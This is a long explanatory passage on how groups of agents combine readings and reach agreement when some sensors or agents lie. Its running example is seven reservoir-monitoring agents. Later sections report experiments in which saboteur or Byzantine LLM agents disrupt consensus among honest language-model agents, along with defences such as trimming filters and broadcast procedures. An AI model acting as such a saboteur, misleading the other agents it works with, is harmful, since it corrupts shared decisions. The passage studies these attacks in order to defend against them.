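With n = 7 and f = 2, a point must lie in at least five intervals. The intervals of A to E all overlap between 39.80 m and 40.00 m, and no point outside that range lies in five. The true level, 39.9 m, is in this range. The whole range is below the threshold except for its endpoint, 40.00 m, so the agents should cut. They also learn that F and G are faulty, because neither of their intervals touches the range that must contain the true level. If D had read 40.05 m, the median would have failed, but the interval method would have produced the same range and the correct decision.

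Marzullo proved that if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the result is no wider than the interval of some working sensor. But the method needs correct tolerances. If the agents believed their sensors were accurate to 0.1 m, no point would lie in more than three of the seven intervals, and the method would return nothing. The agents would then at least know that the tolerance is wrong or that more than two sensors are faulty.

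F and G can do more damage with a smaller lie. If both report 40.25 m, their intervals run from 39.95 m to 40.55 m and overlap with most of the honest ones. The range covered by at least five intervals is then 39.80 m to 40.20 m. It still contains the true level, but it spans the threshold, so the agents can't use it to decide whether to cut. They also have no proof that anyone lied.

Richard Brooks and S. Sitharama Iyengar extended the approach in *Robust Distributed Computing and Sensing Algorithm* (1996). Their algorithm returns a best single value as well as a range. It divides the range at every point where an interval starts or ends, takes the midpoint of each piece that lies in at least n − f intervals, and averages the midpoints, weighting each by the number of intervals that cover it. With the original readings there is only one such piece, from 39.80 m to 40.00 m, so the answer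 is 39.90 m. With the smaller lie there are four pieces:

| Piece (m) | Midpoint (m) | Intervals covering it |
|---|---|---|
| 39.80 to 39.95 | 39.875 | 5 |
| 39.95 to 40.00 | 39.975 | 7 |
| 40.00 to 40.10 | 40.05 | 6 |
| 40.10 to 40.20 | 40.15 | 5 |

The weighted average is 40.01 m, so the agents would not cut. No method in the example is best against both lies and unlucky honest readings:

| Method | F and G report 40.60 m | F and G report 40.25 m | F and G report 40.60 m and D reads 40.05 m |
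|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40.09, no cut | 39.99, cut | 40.11, no cut |
| Median | 39.95, cut | 39.95, cut | 40.05, no cut |
| Marzullo | 39.80 to 40.00, cut | 39.80 to 40.20, undecided | 39.80 to 40.00, cut |
| Brooks–Iyengar | 39.90, cut | 40.01, no cut | 39.90, cut |

Brooks and Iyengar also designed their algorithm for groups without a central computer, where each agent calculates its own answer and a faulty sensor may send different numbers to different agents. If fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the algorithm limits how far apart the honest agents' answers can be, but close answers can still fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If F and G send 40.60 m to A and B but 40.25 m to C, D and E, then A and B compute 39.90 m and cut, while the other three compute 40.01 m and carry on. The honest agents' answers differ by only 11 cm, but the result is a split trigger.

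### Combining degrees of belief

Agents sometimes report how strongly they believe something instead of a measurement. Dempster–Shafer theory lets a source divide its belief among several possibilities and assign some of it to "don't know". Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their beliefs for every pair of possibilities. It discards the pairs that contradict each other, whose total weight is K, and divides the rest by 1 − K so that they add up to 1.

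In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, showed that Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when the sources conflict. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure it is meningitis, the other is 99% sure it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradictory, rescales the remaining 0.0001 to 1, and concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, although both doctors thought that very unlikely.

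The arithmetic is sound if both doctors are completely reliable, because each has ruled out the other's main diagnosis. But such a strong conflict is good evidence that at least one of them is wrong, and dividing by 1 − K discards that evidence. One remedy is to discount each source before combining them. If 10% of each doctor's belief goes to "don't know", the same rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each, a tumour 1%, and leaves 5% undecided. A group that uses Dempster's rule should therefore check K before trusting the result.

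### How many liars blind a fusion centre

Any way of combining reports fails if enough of them are false. In *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2009), Stefano Marano, Vincenzo Matta and Lang Tong studied a central computer that decides between two possibilities using reports from many sensors. They derived the most damaging attack and the smallest fraction of Byzantine (attacker-controlled) sensors that makes the reports useless, assuming that the attackers know which possibility is true.

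For yes-or-no reports the calculation is short. Let p be the chance that an honest sensor says "below" when the level is below the threshold, and q the chance that it says so when the level is not. A fraction α of the sensors is Byzantine, and these always report the opposite of the truth. The fusion centre then receives a share (1 − α)p of "below" reports when the level is below, and (1 − α)q + α when it is not. If the two shares are equal, the reports look the same either way and the centre can only guess. That happens when

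α = (p − q) ÷ (1 + p − q)

With perfect sensors, p = 1 and q = 0, so half the agents must lie to blind the centre. With less accurate sensors, a smaller share is enough. Suppose the reservoir is at either 39.9 m or 40.1 m, and each sensor's error is equally likely to be anything up to 0.3 m in either direction. Then p is 2/3, q is 1/3, and α is 1/4. The two liars, F and G, make up more than a quarter of the seven agents, so they could blind a centre that received only "below" or "not below" from each agent. Adding more sensors does not help if the proportion of liars stays the same.

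*Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites an earlier result that the chance of error still falls exponentially as the number of sensors grows, provided that fewer than half are Byzantine. By the calculation above, this limit is right for yes-or-no reports if the sensors are perfect, or if the attackers know only their own readings and reverse them. In the second case, a reversed report is wrong only as often as an honest one is right.

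These limits rest on simplifying assumptions, usually that the sensors' observations are independent and equally good and that messages reach the centre without errors (*Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, 2014). Many of the results also assume that the number of sensors grows without limit. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues found in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) that these results fail in several cases when the number is finite. For a group of seven, a figure such as a quarter is therefore a rough guide.

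F and G also have a reason not to mount the worst-case attack. To make the reports useless to the centre, they would often have to vote "below" in months when the level is fine, which would help bring about the cuts they want to avoid. If they instead vote "not below" every month, an average of 48% of reports will be "below" when the level is 39.9 m and 24% when it is 40.1 m. A centre that knows they vote this way can still learn about the level from the difference.

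The centre's knowledge of the attackers therefore matters. If it knows which sensor always lies, it can reverse that sensor's reports, which makes them as useful as an honest sensor's. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) derives the best rule for combining reports under two assumptions about the centre's prior knowledge of where the Byzantine sensors are. But attackers can make themselves hard to identify. Those in *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* try to avoid detection by coordinating with each other and behaving honestly some of the time.

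### Phantom cars

Connected vehicles face this problem with much less time to decide. They can share sensor data, so that a car learns about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, but the car must then rely on data from unfamiliar vehicles. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues tested this risk in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024). In their attacks, one vehicle sends others fabricated sensor data that makes a nonexistent object appear on the road or a real one disappear. The receiving car may then brake hard unnecessarily or fail to brake for a real car. The attacks succeeded more than 86% of the time in simulated traffic, and the researchers also carried them out with real vehicles.

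As a defence, each vehicle shares a map of the areas it sees as free or occupied, and the others look for contradictions. If one vehicle reports a car where another sees empty road, at least one of them is wrong. In simulation this detected 91.5% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 3%. That rate may be too high where attacks are rare. If one case in a thousand were an attack, there would be about 33 false alarms for every attack caught. The check also needs an honest vehicle that can see the disputed spot, so it is weakest where only the attacker can see, and a shared view is most useful in those same places.

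### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

A case from Paris in April 2026 shows what can happen when a rule relies on one sensor. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, settled bets on the city's daily high temperature using a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the station's readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before rising to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. Each spike set that day's high, and bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million.

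NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area recorded the spike on 15 April. In DL News's *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, said that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough to cause such a spike. Members of online forums suggested a hair dryer, but nobody has confirmed that.

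News reports give different sums for the winnings, mostly because they count different bets:

| Date | Bet on the day's highest temperature | Stake | Reported winnings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 21°C | $735 | nearly $14,000 | DL News |
| 6 April | not 18°C | not reported | $2,200 | DL News |
| 15 April | not 18°C | $119 | $21,398 | NPR |
| 15 April | 22°C | $500 | over $2,500 | DL News |

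Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, put the largest win on each day at $14,000 and $20,000, which add up to the widely reported total of $34,000. All four bets together come to about $40,000. They also say the winning bet on 6 April was on 22°C, not 21°C. Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, says one bettor won almost €30,000 on 6 April alone, which may be the total for both days. Mealha also dates the second spike to 19 April, but that was the day Polymarket changed stations.

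The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering, citing the data and "physical findings" on one of its instruments. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), by France's gambling regulator, ANJ. In July the regulator still said only that the sensors "may have been hacked".

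If someone did heat the sensor, it correctly measured the air around it, so a digital signature on the data would not have exposed the fraud. Comparison with other stations did expose it, but only afterward. Mealha reports that Polymarket left the results final and refunded nobody. The contract was also unusually easy to manipulate because it depended on the day's maximum, which a few minutes of false readings can set even though they would barely change a daily average.

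If the bets had used the median of the daily highs at three stations, someone would have had to tamper with at least two of them to control the result. But temperatures differ across a city, so the median would have settled a slightly different question. The contract would have had to define "the temperature in Paris" as that median from the start. Polymarket instead switched to a station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April, which left the bets dependent on a single station.

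## Reaching one verdict when some agents are faulty or lying

The median protects the reservoir agents from extreme readings only if they all take the median of the same seven numbers. F and G can prevent that by reporting different values to different agents, which also split the agents using the Brooks–Iyengar algorithm. Suppose again that D reads 40.05 m instead of 39.95 m. F and G report 40.60 m to A, B and C, who each get a median of 40.05 m and carry on. But they report 39.50 m to D and E, who each get a median of 39.80 m and cut. The result is a split trigger, even though every honest agent has applied a sound method correctly.

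Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, describe this problem in the design of SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. The designers had assumed that simple majority voting would keep the processors' clocks and sensor inputs consistent, but gradually realised that it would not. The paper sets a stricter goal, interactive consistency, which requires all honest agents to end up with the same list of values, one for each agent. The list must include each honest agent's actual value, but it can have any value for a liar.

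Once the honest agents share a list, they can all apply the same rule to it, such as taking the median, and get the same answer. F and G can still lie about the water level, but each has to report the same false level to everyone.

### Three agents and one liar

Three agents cannot guarantee interactive consistency if one of them may lie. Lamport and colleagues give a short argument for this, which also works for a water level. Agent A reports its reading to B and C, who then tell each other what A said. Consider three cases:

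| Case | Liar | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B that A said | B tells C that A said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | below | below | not below | below |
| 2 | A | below | not below | not below | below |
| 3 | B | not below | not below | not below | below |

In case 1, A is honest, so B must record "below". Case 2 looks the same to B, so B records "below" there too. In case 3, A is honest, so C must record "not below". C cannot tell case 3 from case 2, so it also records "not below" in case 2. The two honest agents in case 2, B and C, therefore record different values. More questions don't help if the liar gives consistent answers. Pease and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of rounds would not be enough.

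Lamport and colleagues advise readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. This result is correct, and it extends to larger groups. Suppose six agents had a procedure that withstood any two liars. Three agents could then run it by each simulating two of the six. If one of the three lied, at most two of the simulated agents would lie, so the procedure would still work. But the argument above shows that three agents can't withstand one liar, so the six agents can't have such a procedure.

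The same reasoning shows that n agents can be sure of withstanding f liars only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Seven is therefore the smallest group that can be sure of withstanding both F and G, but it could not be sure of withstanding a third liar. The bound is for the worst case, so a smaller group may still agree if its liars are clumsy.

### Relaying what others said

Four agents can reach agreement in two rounds of messages even if one of them lies. In the first round, each agent sends its reading to the other three, and in the second it tells them what it heard. Each agent then has three reports of every other agent's reading, one direct and two relayed. It records the value that at least two of the reports share, or "no value" if all three differ.

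Suppose A, B and C are honest and F lies. B hears A's reading from both A and C, so F cannot change what B records for A by misreporting it. If F sends 40.60 m to A and B and 39.50 m to C, the three honest agents relay what they received, so each sees two reports of 40.60 m and one of 39.50 m and records 40.60 m for F.

With two possible liars, the agents must also relay the relayed reports, because a liar can lie about what it heard, so the exchange takes three rounds. In Lamport and colleagues' version, passing on one agent's reading in a group of seven takes 6 direct messages, 30 relays and 120 relays of relays. Passing on all seven readings takes 1,092 messages. Researchers later found procedures that need far fewer messages.

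They could not reduce the number of rounds in the same way. Fischer and Lynch (1982) first proved, in *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency*, that withstanding f faulty agents can take f + 1 rounds. The computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives a proof for the milder case where faulty agents crash but never lie.

A position is open if later crashes could still change the outcome. Some starting positions must be open. If the round after an open position always settled the outcome, whoever crashed, then two nearly identical versions of that round would lead to opposite verdicts. In a typical pair, F crashes just before sending a message to E in one version and just after sending it in the other. Only E knows which happened. If E crashes at the start of the following round, the surviving agents cannot tell the versions apart, so they must reach the same verdict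 in both. This contradicts the opposite verdicts, so the position can stay open for another round. By crashing one agent per round, an opponent can keep the position open until the end of round f − 1, and a similar argument shows that the agents cannot always decide in round f.

This worst case needs one well-timed failure in every round. Procedures that use random choices can finish in a constant number of rounds on average, whatever the size of the group, although a long run is always possible. For a reservoir agreement with f = 2, three rounds of messages are a negligible delay before a month-long cut, but the delay matters more when a car is deciding whether to brake.

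### What signatures change

A digital signature is a code that only its owner can produce but anyone can check. Signatures expose the lie in case 2. A has to sign "below" for B and "not below" for C, and B and C show each other what they received. Both then hold contradictory statements that only A could have signed, so both know that A is faulty and record "no value". In cases 1 and 3, the liar cannot forge A's signature on a message that A never sent.

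Lamport and colleagues give a procedure with signatures that works for any number of liars, f. Each agent that receives a value for the first time adds its signature and forwards it. By round f + 1, a forwarded message carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is honest and has already sent the value to everyone. Without that last round, a liar could hold back a signed message and show it to a single honest agent too late for that agent to forward it. Signatures therefore do not reduce the number of rounds needed.

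A shared list is also of little use if most of its entries are false. If four of the seven agents lied, signatures would still give everyone the same list, but the liars could set its median to any value. Taking a median or a majority vote safely requires more honest agents than liars, or n ≥ 2f + 1. This may be why Lamport, in a later note on the 1980 paper, says that 2f + 1 processors are enough with signatures, although the paper's procedure has no such minimum. By this count, seven agents that sign their messages can withstand three liars, compared with two without signatures.

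### Five votes out of seven

Agents can also vote on the verdict itself and accept it once a quorum votes the same way. With seven agents and up to two liars, the right quorum is five.

Any two groups of five drawn from seven agents share at least three members, because 5 + 5 − 7 = 3. At most two of those three are liars, so at least one is honest. An honest agent votes only one way, so "below" and "not below" cannot both get five votes.

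A quorum of four is too small. If A, B and C vote "below" while D and E vote "not below", F and G can vote "below" to A, B and C and "not below" to D and E. A, B and C each count five votes for "below", and D and E each count four for "not below", so both sides reach the quorum. A quorum of six is too large because F and G could block every verdict by staying silent.

In general, a quorum q must be larger than (n + f)/2, so that any two quorums share an honest agent. Pease and colleagues use the same condition in their proof. The quorum must also be no larger than n − f, so that the honest agents can reach it without help from the liars. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3f, which is the 3f + 1 bound again.

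A quorum of five prevents opposite verdicts but does not guarantee a verdict. With the original readings, A, B, C and D vote "below" and the other three vote "not below", so neither side has five votes. F and G can also tell A that they vote "below" and tell D the opposite. A then counts six "below" votes and has a verdict, while D counts four and has none. If the votes are signed, A can forward five of the "below" votes to D as proof. A complete procedure also needs rules for further rounds of voting and for which verdicts are acceptable when the honest agents disagree, which is a question of validity.

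### When messages can be late

The procedures so far assume that every message arrives within a known time, so an agent that stays silent must be faulty. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, removed that assumption. In their model, every message eventually arrives exactly once, but it can take any length of time, and agents have no synchronised clocks or timeouts. No agent lies, and at most one crashes. They proved that even then, no procedure without random choices can guarantee a decision.

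Agents can't tell whether another agent has crashed or is just slow. If the other six agents wait for G's vote and G has crashed, they wait forever. If they go ahead without it, G may still be running, and its vote may already have reached some of them and led them to a different verdict from the rest.

The proof first shows that some starting position leaves the outcome open. It then shows that from any open position, the agents can receive any waiting message, perhaps after some other events, and still be in an open position. Repeating this step produces a run in which every message arrives and no agent crashes, yet no agent ever decides.

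The result rules out a guarantee that a procedure will finish. Procedures can still be designed that never produce conflicting verdicts but might stall, or that use random choices to reach a decision with probability 1. Fischer and colleagues note that people can still solve such problems in practice, where networks usually behave better than their model assumes.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied more realistic networks. In one version, message delays have a limit but the agents don't know what it is. In the other, the agents know the limit but it holds only from some unknown moment onwards, for example after an outage ends. Their procedures never allow conflicting verdicts, however badly the network behaves, and they reach a decision once messages arrive on time. The smallest groups that can withstand f faulty agents are:

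| What faulty agents can do | Known limit on delays | Limit unknown, or not yet in force | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | no minimum | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Lie, with signed messages | no minimum | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Lie, with unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

Signatures no longer reduce the number of agents needed once messages can be late. With f = 2, an agent cannot safely wait for more than five votes, because the other two may never come. But if the missing two votes are from honest agents with slow connections, the five include votes from both liars. F and G can sign one vote for A and the opposite vote for E, and A and E may act before they compare the votes they received. Only the overlap between quorums then prevents conflicting verdicts, and that requires 3f + 1 agents.

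### Agreeing approximately

Agents that need only similar numbers can use a simpler method. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) describes a method in which each agent sends its current value to all the others, drops the f highest and f lowest values it receives, and averages some of the rest to get its new value. The agents repeat this until their values are close enough.

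With seven agents and f = 2, each agent drops two values at each end and averages the lowest and highest of the three that remain. Suppose F and G report 40.60 m to A and B, and 39.00 m to C, D and E, in every round:

| After round | A and B (m) | C, D and E (m) | Largest gap between honest agents (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.70, 39.80 | 39.90, 39.95, 40.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 40.00 | 39.80 | 0.20 |
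| 2 | 39.90 | 39.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 39.85 | 39.80 | 0.05 |

Dolev and colleagues prove that if n ≥ 3f + 1, the gap at least halves in every round, whatever the liars send. The honest agents' values also stay within the range of their original readings, because the values they drop include any false ones outside that range. Six rounds are enough to bring the reservoir agents within 1 cm of each other.

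The method also works when delays have no limit. The result of Fischer and colleagues concerns exact agreement, so it doesn't rule this out. Dolev and colleagues' version for such networks needs more than 5f agents to withstand f liars, which means at least eleven agents for two liars. Later researchers lowered the requirement to 3f + 1.

The 3f + 1 bound also applies to approximate agreement when messages arrive on time but are unsigned. Lamport and colleagues show this with generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. If three generals could do that despite one traitor, the commander could use an attack time of 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant with a time near either hour would know what to do, and one with a time in between could ask the other lieutenant. The loyal generals would then reach exact agreement, which is impossible with three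 generals when one is a traitor.

As with Brooks and Iyengar's algorithm, close values can still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. After the first round in the table, A and B are at 40.00 m and do not cut, while the other three do. One more round solves the problem here, but if the values are converging on 40.0 m, the agents may stay on opposite sides no matter how many rounds they run. Approximate agreement is better suited to a duty that changes gradually. If the required cut rose steadily from zero at 40.5 m to 20% at 39.5 m, a 1 cm gap between two agents' values would make their cuts differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

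### Language models without a procedure

The language models that Berdoz and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, had no such procedure and often failed to agree even without liars. In each round, each agent saw a summary of everyone's latest proposals and reasons, then proposed a whole number from 0 to 50. Agents were advised to look at what most others were proposing. Across 600 runs without liars, the success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Qwen3-14B took half as long to agree when the prompt didn't mention possible saboteurs.

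The researchers then added one to four saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents running the larger model. Even one saboteur sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number and usually ran out of rounds before agreeing, so the saboteurs mainly disrupted termination rather than validity.

The saboteurs were also limited because each had to send the same message to everyone. In these conditions, the honest agents could guarantee immediate agreement by all adopting the lowest number proposed in the first round, although that number might be a saboteur's. The experiment therefore shows how badly these models improvise agreement, but provides little evidence about how well they would follow a procedure.

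Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested what happens when ordinary software does part of the work. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, tried to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while a growing number of Byzantine agents interfered. By the 3f + 1 bound, a suitable procedure could withstand up to seven of them. Without a procedure, the honest agents often failed with far fewer. The table shows how often they agreed in ten trials at each setting of the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is:

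| Temperature | No Byzantine agents | Two, without filter | Two, with filter | Four, without filter | Four, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The filter is the trimming step from approximate agreement. If there are f Byzantine agents, software removes the f highest and f lowest proposals before the model sees the rest. The model then chooses its next number freely instead of calculating an average. Without the filter, honest agents facing six Byzantine agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

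These Byzantine agents were easy to filter out because some had instructions to propose numbers near the top of the range and others near the bottom, and trimming removes those values. They also didn't know that the honest agents were using a filter. This explains why the filter kept working even when there were more Byzantine agents than the 3f + 1 bound allows. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer opponent could escape the filter by proposing values inside the honest agents' range. For example, if the honest agents were divided between 24 and 26, it could tell each side that it agreed with them.

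The filter also helped groups with no Byzantine agents. In a test where it always removed six values at each end, these groups agreed in all ten trials, compared with six in ten without it. Part of its benefit may therefore come from giving a weak model a shorter and more uniform list to read.

### Filtering answers by quality

Trimming works on numbers, which agents can put in order. In May 2026, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* introduced *Self-Anchored Consensus*, which extends the idea to written answers. Each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and scores how likely each one is to be correct. It discards up to F answers, starting with the lowest-scoring, but only those that score below its own. F is the number of unreliable neighbours it allows for. The agent then revises its answer in light of the rest, and the agents repeat this for several rounds.

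An earlier method asked each agent to report its confidence in its own answer. A liar can defeat this by always claiming full confidence. In one test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol worked on mathematics competition problems alongside three adversaries that always claimed full confidence. With Self-Anchored Consensus, the majority of the honest agents ended with the right answer on 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10.0% with the earlier method.

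Three liars in seven is more than the 3f + 1 bound allows, but the test doesn't contradict the bound, because a capable model can check a mathematical answer itself and doesn't have to rely on counting votes. The four honest agents had solved every problem before they communicated, so they would have done better to ignore the others. The method protected them from most of the harm the discussion could have done.

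The reservoir agents, by contrast, cannot tell from F's report of 40.60 m that it is false, and a stronger model could not work out the true level by thinking harder about the report. Self-Anchored Consensus is therefore more useful for disputes about reasoning, such as whether someone has calculated a monthly average correctly, than for disputes about sensor readings. It can also fail if an agent is confidently wrong and discards the correct answers.

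### Do stronger models agree more easily?

The best evidence on a more capable model comes from a game without liars. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and gave them up to 50 rounds to agree unanimously on red or blue. Half the agents earned £0.20 if the group chose red and £0.15 if it chose blue, and the payoffs were reversed for the other half. Nobody earned anything without unanimity. Each agent saw only its neighbours' choices.

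Groups running GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180 games. Groups running one of six open-source models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games in total, although they played under a wider range of conditions. In comparable experiments, groups of people agreed between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol did better mainly because it gave up its preferred colour more readily when most of its neighbours chose the other one.

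GPT-5.6 Sol could still fail because of the network's shape. It never reached agreement when the 36 agents formed nine tight groups of four, with few links between the groups and no way to send messages. Each group could settle on its own colour and have little reason to change it. The model's readiness to follow its neighbours might also make it easier for a liar to mislead, but the experiment did not test this.

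No published tests appear to show whether models released since then, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, can reach agreement when some of them lie. The low success rates of the small Qwen and Llama models are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do. Even a model that always succeeded in such tests would not provide the guarantee of a proven procedure, because a new opponent might tell a lie that the tests did not include.

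### Letting software handle the agreement

Designers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using models to judge the evidence and conventional software to reach agreement. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes such a system. Worker agents answer a user's question, and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The agents send answers and scores through an established broadcast procedure, which prevents a lying agent from giving different versions to different evaluators.

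Each evaluator then combines the scores for an answer using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sets of scores. Like the ordinary median, it limits the influence of extreme values as long as most evaluators are honest. Since the honest evaluators have the same scores and use the same formula, they choose the same answer. The system has no leader, so a liar cannot stall the group by leading it. Its guarantees depend on messages arriving within a known time.

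The reservoir agents could divide the work in the same way. A model could read the sensor logs and decide what level to report, while ordinary code exchanged the seven reports, calculated the median and determined the verdict from it. The model then could not run out of rounds or change its answer during the vote.

AI agents can also help write such code. Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, gave coding agents a library of known techniques, a software framework and tools for writing computer-checked proofs. The agents designed, built and checked a new agreement procedure for databases with copies in several parts of the world, in about 24 hours and for about $200 in computing costs. It was faster on average than the best existing procedures when the workload included updates. The same tools uncovered four unreported flaws in existing procedures that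 could break their safety guarantees. This supports Lamport and colleagues' warning about informal reasoning.

Without these aids, a coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol made only small improvements to an existing procedure in 20 attempts. Many of its versions could stop working while most servers were still running. The computer-checked proof of the new procedure covers safety but not termination, so it does not rule out stalling either. The new procedure also builds on methods for servers that may crash but do not lie, so it would not protect the reservoir agents from F and G.

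## What a verdict guarantees when honest agents disagree

An agreement procedure can give every honest agent the same verdict while guaranteeing little about whether it is right. Under strong validity, the usual guarantee, honest agents that all start with the same value must decide on that value. If even one honest agent starts with a different value, any decision is allowed, including a value that only a dishonest agent proposed. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues (2024), in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement*, give the example of agents that must agree on a room's temperature. Small measurement errors make their honest readings differ, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

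Strong validity also allows either verdict when honest agents dispute a trigger. Agents A to D read levels below 40.0 m and E reads 40.10 m, so "below" and "not below" are both valid. The agents could therefore miss the trigger while following a procedure proved correct. Researchers have proposed stronger conditions that tie the decision more closely to what honest agents observed.

### An honest agent's own value

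Honest-input validity requires the decision to be a value that some honest agent proposed. Some papers call this "strong validity" too. The requirement adds nothing for yes-or-no questions, because when honest agents disagree, each answer was proposed by at least one of them.

It does add something for numbers, but it requires many agents. *Quick Order Fairness* (Cachin, Mićić and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Matthias Fitzi and Juan Garay that it requires n > |V|f, where |V| is the number of possible values. If the group were no larger than |V|f, the agents could split into |V| camps of at most f agents, each camp proposing a different value. Whichever value was chosen, everyone who proposed it might be lying. If the reservoir agents report levels to the nearest centimetre between 39 m and 41 m, there are 201 possible values, so withstanding two liars would take at least 403 agents.

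Berdoz and colleagues applied this standard to their language models, counting a run as valid only if the agents settled on a number that an honest agent had started with. There were 51 possible numbers, so guaranteeing a valid result with even one saboteur would have required at least 52 agents. The groups with saboteurs had only 9 to 12 agents, so no procedure could have ruled out an invalid number.

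A less demanding option is to let the agents decide "no verdict" when they cannot be sure that a value came from an honest agent. *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Early Stopping, Optimal Resilience and Polynomial Complexity* (2015) presents a procedure in which any other decision must be the starting value of at least f + 1 honest agents, which is three for the reservoir agents. Three honest agents will often all vote "below", even though their exact readings will seldom match. The reservoir agreement would need to state what happens when there is no verdict.

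### Following the honest majority

No procedure can guarantee that the verdict will follow the majority of honest agents, even if every message arrives on time. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, prove a general test for which conditions on the verdict can be guaranteed in such networks. A condition passes if, for any list of reports the agents might receive, one decision is acceptable for every list that can be left after crossing out up to f reports, since any of those might be lies. If a condition passes, some procedure can achieve it with signed messages, and also without signatures if n > 3f.

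The honest-majority condition fails the test on the original reservoir votes (four for "below" and three against). Crossing out F and G leaves 4 to 1 for "below", but crossing out A and B leaves 3 to 2 for "not below". The agents can't tell which pair is lying, so no verdict is safe in both cases.

Fitzi and Garay proposed a weaker condition in *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003). Under δ-differential validity, the value decided may trail any other value by at most δ honest supporters. If messages arrive on time, the reservoir agents can share one list of votes and take the majority. The two liars can add at most two votes to the weaker side, so δ is 2. They can overturn an honest majority of 3 to 2, but not one of 4 to 1.

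The guarantee is weaker if there is no limit on how late messages can arrive. Cachin and colleagues cite Fitzi and Garay's proof that δ must then be at least 2f, which is 4 for the reservoir agents. Only a lead of 5 to 0 is large enough, and strong validity already covers that case. The same is true of any group with the minimum of 3f + 1 agents. In larger groups, the guarantee can also cover honest majorities that are not unanimous. With 15 agents and two liars, for example, an honest majority of 9 to 4 would be safe.

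The tolerance doubles because agents that wait for only n − f votes may count f lies and also miss f honest votes. Suppose A to D vote "below", E votes "not below", and no votes have arrived from F and G. If F and G are the faulty agents, the honest majority is 4 to 1 for "below". But if A and B are lying, and F and G are honest agents with slow connections who voted "not below", the honest majority is 3 to 2 for "not below".

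In *On the Validity of Consensus*, Civit and colleagues prove that a similar test applies to networks that are unreliable at first but eventually deliver messages on time. A decision must be acceptable whatever the missing agents saw and whichever of the others are lying. They also show that when n ≤ 3f, the only achievable conditions are those that some fixed answer, such as "not below" every month, always satisfies.

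Designers who don't know whether messages will arrive on time face a trade-off. Constantinescu and colleagues show that any useful condition requires n > 2s + a, where n is the number of agents, s is the number of liars the group can withstand if messages are on time, and a is the number it can withstand if they are not. Seven agents that sign their messages can be designed to withstand two liars in either case. If they are designed to withstand three when messages are on time, their guarantee when messages are late holds only if every agent is honest.

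### Staying within the honest range

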